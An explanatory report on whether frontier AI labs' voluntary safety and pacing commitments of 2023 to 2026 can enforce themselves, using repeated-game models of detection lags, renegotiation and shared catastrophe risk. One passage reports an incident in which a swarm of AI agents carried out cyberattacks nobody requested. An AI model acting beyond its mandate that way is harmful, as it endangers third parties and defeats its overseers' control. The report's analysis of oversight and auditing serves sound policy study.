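# How frontier AI labs' safety commitments could enforce themselves without an outside enforcer

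## What the labs have promised and what self-enforcement means

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to publish the results, to let outsiders check their work and, from September 2026, to slow down. Most of these safety promises are voluntary, meaning that no court or regulator can penalise a lab for breaking them. The labs may still keep them. Merchants, trade associations, cartels and the operators of hazardous plants have sometimes enforced agreements among themselves without help from the state and sometimes failed to, and many economists and legal scholars have studied why.

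In that scholarship, private ordering means rules that a group makes and enforces for itself, without relying on courts or regulators. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the others would respond. Such an agreement does not rely on goodwill, and is needed only for labs whose managers would break their word if the lab gained by it.

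### The promises in date order

The labs made their first joint promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden White House a set of commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described them at the time as non-binding. Eight more companies, including IBM, Adobe and Salesforce, joined that September, according to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023).

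The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments. Companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming of major new models, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and to publish a report on each significant release, covering the safety evaluations and the model's limitations. They also agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, which is loose enough that a company could share very little and still keep its word. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best model the company already had. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force,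 and the text includes no penalty for breaking them.

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Some were from outside the United States, such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Again, there was no penalty for failing to publish one.

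Some companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, before Seoul, and twelve had done so by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology, "High" meant that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger.

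These promises are more exact than anything in the 2023 text because they tie a stated action to a stated trigger. But the lab sets the threshold and usually decides whether a model has crossed it. All twelve frameworks also contained provisions for updating the policy, so a lab that finds its own rule inconvenient might amend it instead of breaking it.

The pacing statements all came on Saturday, 12 September 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports the times of the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now contains xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m.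 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of course: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training. It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He set out three steps:

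1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can verify that the lab is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and on its own. The joint limits are still a proposal, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also limited any slowdown to the lead that US companies hold over Chinese ones. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a general direction that day, but none of the quoted statements includes a rate, date or test that a rival could use to show that the speaker had broken a commitment. The same night, David Sacks,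 an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government.

On 29 September 2026 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it together with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, both signatories in 2023, are not among the six companies. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full, commits each company to four layers of control:

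1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (alignment being the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
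3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether those same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Seventeen days after the statements of 12 September, the labs signed a document about checking their models. None of its four layers commits them to building the models more slowly. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

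The Accord also attaches no consequence to a breach, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out within days. The federal government has since pressed the companies but has not legislated. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned them in October that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. However, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

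In early December the six companies accepted deadlines, set out in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, a company without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will clearly have missed a deadline that its rivals may have met, whereas before December it could say that it was looking for one.

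### Who can make a promise hold

Suppose a lab promises not to release a model until the model passes certain tests, then releases it early to get ahead of a rival. There are broadly four ways the lab might be made to regret this or be deterred from doing it.

The first is conscience. Managers and staff keep the promise because they think breaking it would be wrong. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On its face, the Accord relies on little besides conscience. The board committee arguably belongs here too. It has real power over the company's managers, but it is part of the company, and its members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

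Or the injured party may respond, as usually happens in trade, where a buyer who receives bad goods stops buying from that seller. Safety promises fit this pattern less well. A rival that lost customers while waiting for its own tests is an injured party and can respond by dropping its own restraint. But most of the danger falls on members of the public, who signed nothing and may have no dealings with the lab to break off.

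A whole group can also respond to a breach, including people who were not harmed by it. Other labs might exclude the offender from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which most leading US labs share safety information and practices. Engineers might turn down its job offers, and corporate customers might switch to its competitors. If enough people learn of the breach and care enough to act, they can hurt the lab far more than any single victim could.

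The last kind is the third-party enforcer, an outsider such as a court or regulator with the power to penalise a breach. A self-enforcing agreement works without this outsider. It cannot count on conscience either, so it has to depend on how injured parties and the group respond to a breach.

An evaluator who only observes and reports is a monitor, not a third-party enforcer, though the two may do much the same work from day to day. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can issue orders and impose fines, whereas an evaluator from METR who finds that a lab has skipped a test can only report it. Whether the lab then faces consequences depends on who hears the report and what they do about it. Under the Accord, the external auditor's findings go to a committee of the lab's own board, and the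 signatories did not commit to publishing them. The auditor therefore informs the people best placed to fix a fault, but customers and rival labs may hear nothing.

### Five kinds of promise

The commitments overlap a good deal, so they are easier to reason about when grouped by what a lab promises to do than by signing occasion. They fall into five kinds.

| Kind of promise | What the lab undertakes | Where labs have made it |
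|---|---|---|
| Publishing | To make public its safety framework and its test results | White House commitments, 2023; Seoul, 2024 |
| Sharing information | To tell other labs or governments about dangerous capabilities, threats and good practice | White House commitments, 2023; regular meetings under the Accord, 2026 |
| Admitting evaluators | To let outsiders test models or inspect the lab's safety work | External red-teaming, 2023; Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the Accord's external auditors, 2026 |
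| Holding back a release | Not to deploy a model, or in some cases not to go on developing it, until safeguards are adequate | Most safety frameworks, from 2023 |
| Pacing | To slow the growth of capabilities | Statements of 12 September 2026 |

These kinds of commitment differ in how much a lab gives up to keep them and in how easily others can see a breach. Anyone who looks can see that a safety framework is missing, and writing one costs little for a company of this size. Holding back a finished model may mean losing months of sales to a competitor. Pacing may require a larger sacrifice, and the relevant facts (how much computing power a lab is using, and on what) are mostly known only inside the company.

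### Where the law already reaches

Two statutes now give some of these promises legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The duty to comply matters most, because it legally binds a lab to hold back a dangerous model if its framework says it will. California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds, and it may revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The penalty is also small relative to the size of these companies. Basu cited a report that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

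The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. It requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to a summary by CGTN (2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs may sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

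The United States has no federal equivalent. An executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary framework, for sharing advanced models. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed it but told CGTN that the government needed the power to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

The law backs publishing fairly well, at least for labs that do business in California or Europe. It backs withholding a release to the extent that a lab's own framework provides for it. It requires labs to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to share safety findings generally with competitors. Neither statute requires a lab to keep outside evaluators working inside the company on the terms Anthropic has offered. Neither limits how fast a lab may improve its models, so labs can rely only on one another's responses to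 enforce commitments about pacing.

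## When keeping a promise pays more than breaking it

Whether rivals can hold a lab to its word depends on what the lab would gain by breaking it and what it would lose when the others react. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the parties judge for themselves whether anyone has broken the agreement and whether to continue it. A party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Telser applied the idea to a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly, and to groups of sellers choosing between colluding and competing.

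In a 1987 book chapter of the same title, Telser added that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering the breach. So the party that broke the agreement can lose no more than the agreement was worth to it, and loses nothing until the other party finds out.

### The condition, step by step

Suppose several labs have each promised to hold back every new model until it passes a set of safety tests. Each lab earns a quarterly profit of C when all of them keep the promise, D when it secretly breaks the promise while the others keep it, and P once everyone has abandoned it. D is larger than C because an early release wins customers. P has to be smaller than C, or the labs would have nothing to lose by letting the agreement collapse.

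Whether keeping a promise pays also depends on two other quantities. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a lab gives to a payoff one quarter later. If d is 0.9, a profit of 100 next quarter is worth 90 now. The detection lag, k, is the number of quarters the other labs take to learn of a breach. Once they learn of it, they drop the promise for good.

1. A lab that keeps the promise earns C every quarter. The present value is C + dC + d²C + …, which adds up to C / (1 − d).
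2. A lab that breaks it earns D for k quarters and P in every quarter after that. The present value is D(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d).
3. Keeping the promise pays at least as well if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives C ≥ D − dᵏ(D − P).
4. Rearranging gives the condition: **dᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)**.

The numerator is the temptation, which is the extra profit from cheating while others comply. The denominator is the full drop in the cheater's profit when the others respond.

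Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10, D is 16 and P is 6. The threshold is then 6/10, or 0.6. If the other labs find out after one quarter, the cheater gains 6 once and then loses 4 in every later quarter, so the promise holds as long as d is at least 0.6. If they need four quarters, the cheater gains 6 four times before losing anything, so d must be at least about 0.88.

Economists worked out this arithmetic mainly for firms that keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts with two firms selling the same product. Each earns half the joint profit while both hold the price, a cheater takes all of it, and a price war leaves nothing. Holding the price is therefore worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least one half. If a cheater profits for T periods before its rival reacts, the discount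 factor raised to the power T must be at least one half. The report also describes how the US government made collusion harder by buying vaccines in bulk. Larger and rarer auctions gave each bidder more to gain by undercutting the others and delayed any retaliation. Labs that compete through a few very large model releases may be in a similar position.

For a promise that is easy to keep and easy to observe, such as publishing a safety framework, D barely exceeds C and k is close to zero. Even an impatient lab should keep such a promise if it would lose something when all the others stopped keeping theirs. For pacing, D and k may both be large, and it is less obvious that labs earn more when all of them slow down than when none do. If they do not, the fraction is 1 or more, and no discount factor below 1 can satisfy the condition.

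### What the discount factor has to cover

A lab that needs a return of about 13 per cent a year has a discount factor of roughly 0.97 per quarter. With the profits above, it would keep its promise even if a breach stayed hidden for 16 quarters, so ordinary impatience is hardly a problem in this example.

But a lab's choice also depends on whether the rivalry will last long enough for its rivals to punish it. Suppose that each quarter brings a 25 per cent chance that the rivalry ends, perhaps because one lab pulls irreversibly ahead or a government takes control. A future profit counts only if the rivalry lasts long enough for the lab to earn it, so the effective discount factor is 0.97 × 0.75, or about 0.73. At a lag of one quarter, the promise still holds because 0.73 is above 0.6. Keeping it is worth 36.7 and breaking it 32.0. At a lag of two quarters, the promise fails because 0.73 squared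 is about 0.53, which is below 0.6. Breaking it is then worth 39.3, while keeping it is still worth 36.7.

| Detection lag | Lowest discount factor at which the promise holds | Highest chance per quarter of the rivalry ending, if the plain factor is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.60 | 38% |
| 2 quarters | 0.77 | 20% |
| 3 quarters | 0.84 | 13% |
| 4 quarters | 0.88 | 9% |

In at least one market where researchers have estimated both, the chance that a participant leaves is much larger than the cost of tying up capital. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) covers computer operators who pledge deposits through a blockchain system called EigenLayer and forfeit them if they cheat. Operators left at an estimated rate of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a day, while tying up their capital cost at most 0.02 per cent a day. Frontier labs are a very different business,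 and any figures for them could only be guesses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies a related condition to AI governance, does not measure the discount factor or the chances of detection.

Growth, by contrast, makes the promise easier to keep. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow at a rate g, the discount factor is in effect multiplied by (1 + g), because a cheater puts larger future profits at risk. If all three profits in the example grew by 10 per cent a quarter, the effective factor would rise from 0.73 to 0.80, and the promise would hold with a lag of two quarters. They add that growing markets attract new firms, which can undo the benefit.

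Besides the invented profits, the example assumes that the same figures apply to every lab in every quarter. The other labs always discover a breach after exactly k quarters and never raise a false alarm, whereas real detection is noisy. Their response is total and permanent. The end of the rivalry affects honest and dishonest labs in the same way, and no lab considers the harm it would suffer if a rushed model caused a disaster.

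The assumption that these figures stay constant is especially doubtful in AI, where computing power grows quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. The later one of them secretly resumes, the faster it can make the same progress, and the less time the other has to respond. In an illustrative example, cooperation can last only until month 18.9. Labs that agreed to slow down while still buying chips would face the same difficulty, and a lag that was tolerable at the start might not be a year later.

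### Why mutual breach can be stable too

Passing the test makes it possible for labs to keep a promise. It does not mean that they will.

The reason is a game theory result called the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states and extends it. Each player in a repeated game has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can force it down to. If the players are patient enough, any feasible set of payoffs above those floors can arise in equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. There are some technical exceptions when there are more than two players. An earlier version by the economist James Friedman uses the same threat as the calculation above, that after any breach everyone permanently returns to what they would do if they met only once.

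The labs in the example could therefore settle on full testing, on half the tests, or on one lab testing more than the rest. They could also settle on no testing at all. This outcome requires no patience, because a lab that expects every rival to release untested models only loses customers by delaying its release to run tests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a shared risk of disaster and finds that restraint and racing can still both be equilibria when that risk is intermediate.

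Ivaldi and colleagues concede that the theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. Much depends on what the parties expect of one another, so public statements may affect the outcome even if they carry no penalty. The pacing statements of September 2026 gave each lab some reason to think that the others would also show restraint. But the statements gave no rate, so a lab that wanted to match its rivals' restraint could not tell how much was needed.

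An experiment suggests that whether developers act safely depends a good deal on their early moves and their rivals' moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, and those who began unsafely tended to continue that way. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses, and the players were individuals, not companies. Still, the behaviour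 is consistent with people settling into whichever pattern the first few rounds establish.

### Promises with a known end

Suppose the labs know that their agreement will last exactly eight quarters and that they will race afterwards whatever happens. In the eighth quarter, no lab can threaten to withdraw future cooperation, because there will be none, so every lab breaks the promise. In the seventh, the labs already expect cooperation to stop in the eighth, so threatening to stop it then deters nobody, and they break the promise in the seventh as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so the labs break the promise from the start.

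Fudenberg and Maskin give the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. When the players repeat the game a fixed and known number of times, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every round. An uncertain end avoids this problem. If the game has a 25 per cent chance of ending each quarter, there is always a 75 per cent chance of another quarter, so the players always have future gains to lose by cheating.

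Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the US lead over China. If every lab could forecast the month that lead would run out, each would know roughly when its rivals would stop holding back, and might prefer to stop first. A pacing agreement with a fixed expiry date has the same weakness unless a lab's chance of renewal depends on how it behaved.

In practice people often do cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. They discuss an explanation that David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed in the early 1980s, based on players' uncertainty about each other's motives. Suppose there is a small chance that a rival's managers would keep the promise on principle as long as everyone else did. A purely self-interested lab may then keep its own promise until near the end, because its rivals will go on cooperating while they think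 it might be principled. Principled labs may therefore help sustain an agreement even if most labs are self-interested, provided that rivals cannot tell which labs are principled.

### A lab that expects to win

In the calculation above, the chance of the rivalry ending was the same for everyone, and Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar assumption about innovation. In each period of their model, there is a probability ρ that one of two firms makes a breakthrough and drives the other out. This lowers the effective discount factor to (1 − ρ) times the ordinary one, which makes cheating more tempting even though a cheater is no more likely than an honest firm to make the breakthrough.

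A lab that secretly skips a slowdown probably improves its chance of winning the race. In the example with a lag of one quarter, keeping the promise was worth 4.7 more than breaking it. Suppose the eventual winner collects a prize worth 100 in today's money, equal to ten quarters of ordinary profit, and cheating raises a lab's chance of winning by five percentage points. Cheating then brings an extra 5, which is enough to make breaking the promise pay more than keeping it. With a larger prize, a smaller increase in the chance of winning would be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a compatible result using a model that includes a shared risk of catastrophe. In its baseline scenario, most of the incentive to race comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

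A leading lab may also lose less from punishment. If it would still earn 9 a quarter after the agreement collapsed, while its rivals would earn 6, its threshold at a lag of one quarter rises from 0.6 to 0.86. Ivaldi and colleagues find that a firm with lower costs than its rival is likewise harder to discipline, because it can do well in a price war. They suggest giving such a firm a larger share of the gains from cooperating, but not so large that its rival would rather cheat. Safety testing has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps letting the leader write the standards to suit itself.

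Labs that are behind may be more likely to cheat than the leader. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often, and players who were behind more often. The effect of being ahead was statistically weak and depended on what the player had done in the previous round. But it fits the rules of the game, because a leader who took risks could lose a race it was already winning. A lagging lab that expects rivals to force it out of the market has little future profit to protect, however much it values the future.

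### More parties

Adding firms usually makes an agreement harder to sustain. In the pricing model of Ivaldi and colleagues, n firms share the profit equally, so each has less to lose as n grows, while a cheater can still capture the entire market. The discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. With the effective discount factor of 0.73 used earlier, three firms could sustain the agreement but four could not. The White House Accord's signatories include five frontier labs and Nvidia.

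Those thresholds probably overstate the difficulty for labs, because a lab that releases a model early does not take every customer from its rivals. The number of parties does not appear in the condition derived above, so it matters only if it changes C, D, P or the time needed to detect a breach. Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs rises, assuming that the industry's total danger does not depend on their number.

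Evidence from collusion is mixed on whether cooperation requires few firms of similar size. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined the European Commission's merger decisions and found that the Commission expects tacit collusion almost only between two firms of similar size. Yet the cartels that authorities have prosecuted have six members on average, often of very unequal size (Davies and Olczak, 2008). The difference is probably that cartel members talk to one another and can agree on terms. Labs that negotiate openly about safety are closer to cartels in this respect, so their number alone need not prevent cooperation.

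Existing firms have less to lose by letting cooperation collapse if newcomers outside the agreement are likely to compete the profits away anyway. If an entrant does this with probability μ in each period, Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold for two firms at 1/(2 − μ), which approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. A lab that expects a non-signatory to overtake the whole group next year has little reason to protect the group's agreement.

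### The temptation to forgive

Abandoning the promise to punish a lab that broke it also hurts the labs that kept it. In the example, each of them drops from 10 a quarter to 6. The offender can therefore propose that they all overlook the breach and start again, and each of its rivals would earn more by agreeing. But if a lab expects to be forgiven, it can break the promise and earn 16 a quarter until the others find out, then 10 a quarter afterward. At any discount factor, that is better than the steady 10 it would earn by keeping the promise, so the promise fails from the start.

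*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) questions whether threats that hurt both sides are credible when the parties can talk after a breach, since both would gain from dropping the punishment. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly, which would give an offender a convenient occasion to ask the others not to punish it.

A threat to punish a breach can survive renegotiation if the punisher gains from carrying it out. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 a round when they cooperate and nothing when both cheat. A lone cheater earns 3 and its victim loses 1. After a breach, the offender must cooperate for a set number of rounds while the other player cheats. The punisher earns 3 a round instead of 2, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The offender accepts the losses because it can then return to earning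 2, and if it refuses, its punishment starts again. Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only constant cheating would survive renegotiation in this game. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproved the conjecture by showing that sufficiently patient players can use punishments that benefit the punisher to sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

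The equivalent for labs might be for an offender to hold back its next model for some months after the model has passed its tests, while its rivals sell theirs. This would cost the rivals nothing and might win them customers. Such a penalty is not always possible, however. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when two firms compete on price, full collusion survives renegotiation only if each firm receives almost a third or more of the joint profit, which rules out an agreement between a dominant firm and a very small one.

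Forgiveness may also be harder to get than it is in these models, because people who have seen a party cheat tend to doubt its next promise. *Reneging and Renegotiation* adds this distrust to the theory and finds that it allows much more cooperation in some games but rules out the most efficient outcomes in others. A lab caught breaking a safety promise might therefore be unable to regain its rivals' cooperation with an apology and a new pledge, and might have to accept closer inspection before they trust it again.

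## Models of an AI race in which every lab shares the risk of disaster

So far this report has treated a broken safety promise as a commercial matter. But a disaster caused by a rushed model could ruin the lab that rushed it along with everyone else. That risk makes cheating less attractive and makes the race that would follow a breach worth less to all the labs. If the danger is great enough, a lab might want to slow down for its own sake, provided its rivals did too.

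Two of the labs' leaders said roughly this at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. His reply began "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In a separate session he said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei answered "I would prefer that", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

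The World Economic Forum transcript shows that Amodei was talking about foreign adversaries when he added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Three economic models from 2026 bear on whether he is right. This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. No developer sees a rival's choice and responds to it, so the model cannot show whether rivals would keep a promise to each other.

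### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

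There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more capable firm exceeds it, disaster can strike at any time. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes given that it has not struck yet, never falls as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's capability does. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. Pacing in this model means keeping exactly to the threshold. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β), which is slower but carries no risk. Both firms discount future profit at a rate r.

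The hazard may keep rising during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much as the real one. The cutoffs then follow in four steps:

1. If both firms pace forever, each unit of current profit is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) to its owner.
2. If both race forever, it is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).
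3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.
4. Suppose instead that a firm in the lead slows to the threshold while its rival races on. The leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If λ is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival never will.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
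|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In the lowest region, a firm that races forever earns at least the value in step 2, whatever its rival does. That is more than it would earn by pacing, so no promise to pace can hold.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A unit of current profit is worth 0.40 if both firms pace and about 0.345 if both race, so each does 16 per cent better when both pace. Neither firm can get this gain alone. A firm that is slightly ahead could slow down until its rival catches up and then resume racing, but it would earn 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore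 race too, although both would prefer to pace.

In this region, a threat to race forever if either firm departs from the agreed path can keep both firms pacing. Each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so the detection lag in the earlier incentive condition is zero. The agreement can then hold whenever each firm values joint pacing at least as much as a joint race. This condition is easier to meet when safety progress is faster, the hazard is higher or the firms are more patient.

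The middle region may still be unsafe for two reasons. First, models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and if safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader loses too much by waiting for it to catch up and races forever. A pledge to pace may therefore fail if the labs make it too late. Second, the most profitable agreement may be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough (r + λ < α, with a constant hazard), two firms can earn more than the pacing payoff through a self-enforcing agreement to take turns at risky development, which does not protect the public.

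### What hidden models do to a pacing agreement

Labs use models internally before release, and rivals may not know how capable these models are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L. A new model becomes visible, and begins to earn profit and create danger, only after L has passed. A firm that secretly stops pacing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can exceed full speed.

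In the same case, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the value of cheating is 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), where L is the lag. With no lag, this is 0.345, the same as in an open race and less than the 0.40 from pacing. The value of cheating reaches 0.40 when L is about 0.61, and the agreement fails if the lag is any longer. In a lag of 0.61, a racing firm would multiply its profit by about 3.4 if its rival stood still.

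In the model, pacing can survive a fairly long period of secrecy only because this hazard is close to the upper cutoff. At the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing and racing are worth the same, so pacing cannot survive any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can survive a lag of any length. A firm may therefore gain by showing its unreleased models to outside evaluators, because a rival that can check its progress has less reason to race ahead in secret.

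Fudenberg and Koh chose these parameters to illustrate the theory, not to describe real labs. The model has only two firms, development costs them nothing, and the safety threshold rises regardless of how much they spend on safety. The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When stopping is final

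Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a harsher version of the problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, after which it can never restart. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward rather than from using existing technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. While both are still developing, a firm can ask whether one more step would be worth the risk if its rival stood still from now on. This assumption overstates the value of the step, since the rival is still moving and will take back some of the gain. Eventually the hazard is so high that the step is not worthwhile even under this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm develops the technology beyond this point.

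The proof works backward from the second firm's choice. If one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival faces a competitor that is standing still, and it prefers to stop too. Each firm knows this beforehand, so it can stop first and rely on the other to follow without either making a promise.

Firms that can observe each other perfectly eventually stop racing, but competition for customers can make them stop dangerously late. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the technology reaches about 1.0, with about a 22 per cent chance of disaster along the way. If market shares depend on who is ahead, they can continue to about 3.5, which raises the chance of disaster to 78 per cent.

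A delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped makes stopping first less attractive. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to the rival, whose continued development still endangers both. When the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, however, delayed news alone does little harm. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to each firm, and stopping together immediately is worth 10. The hazard is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. The firms can get stuck in an endless race only if news of a stop takes, on average, more than 15 times that long to arrive.

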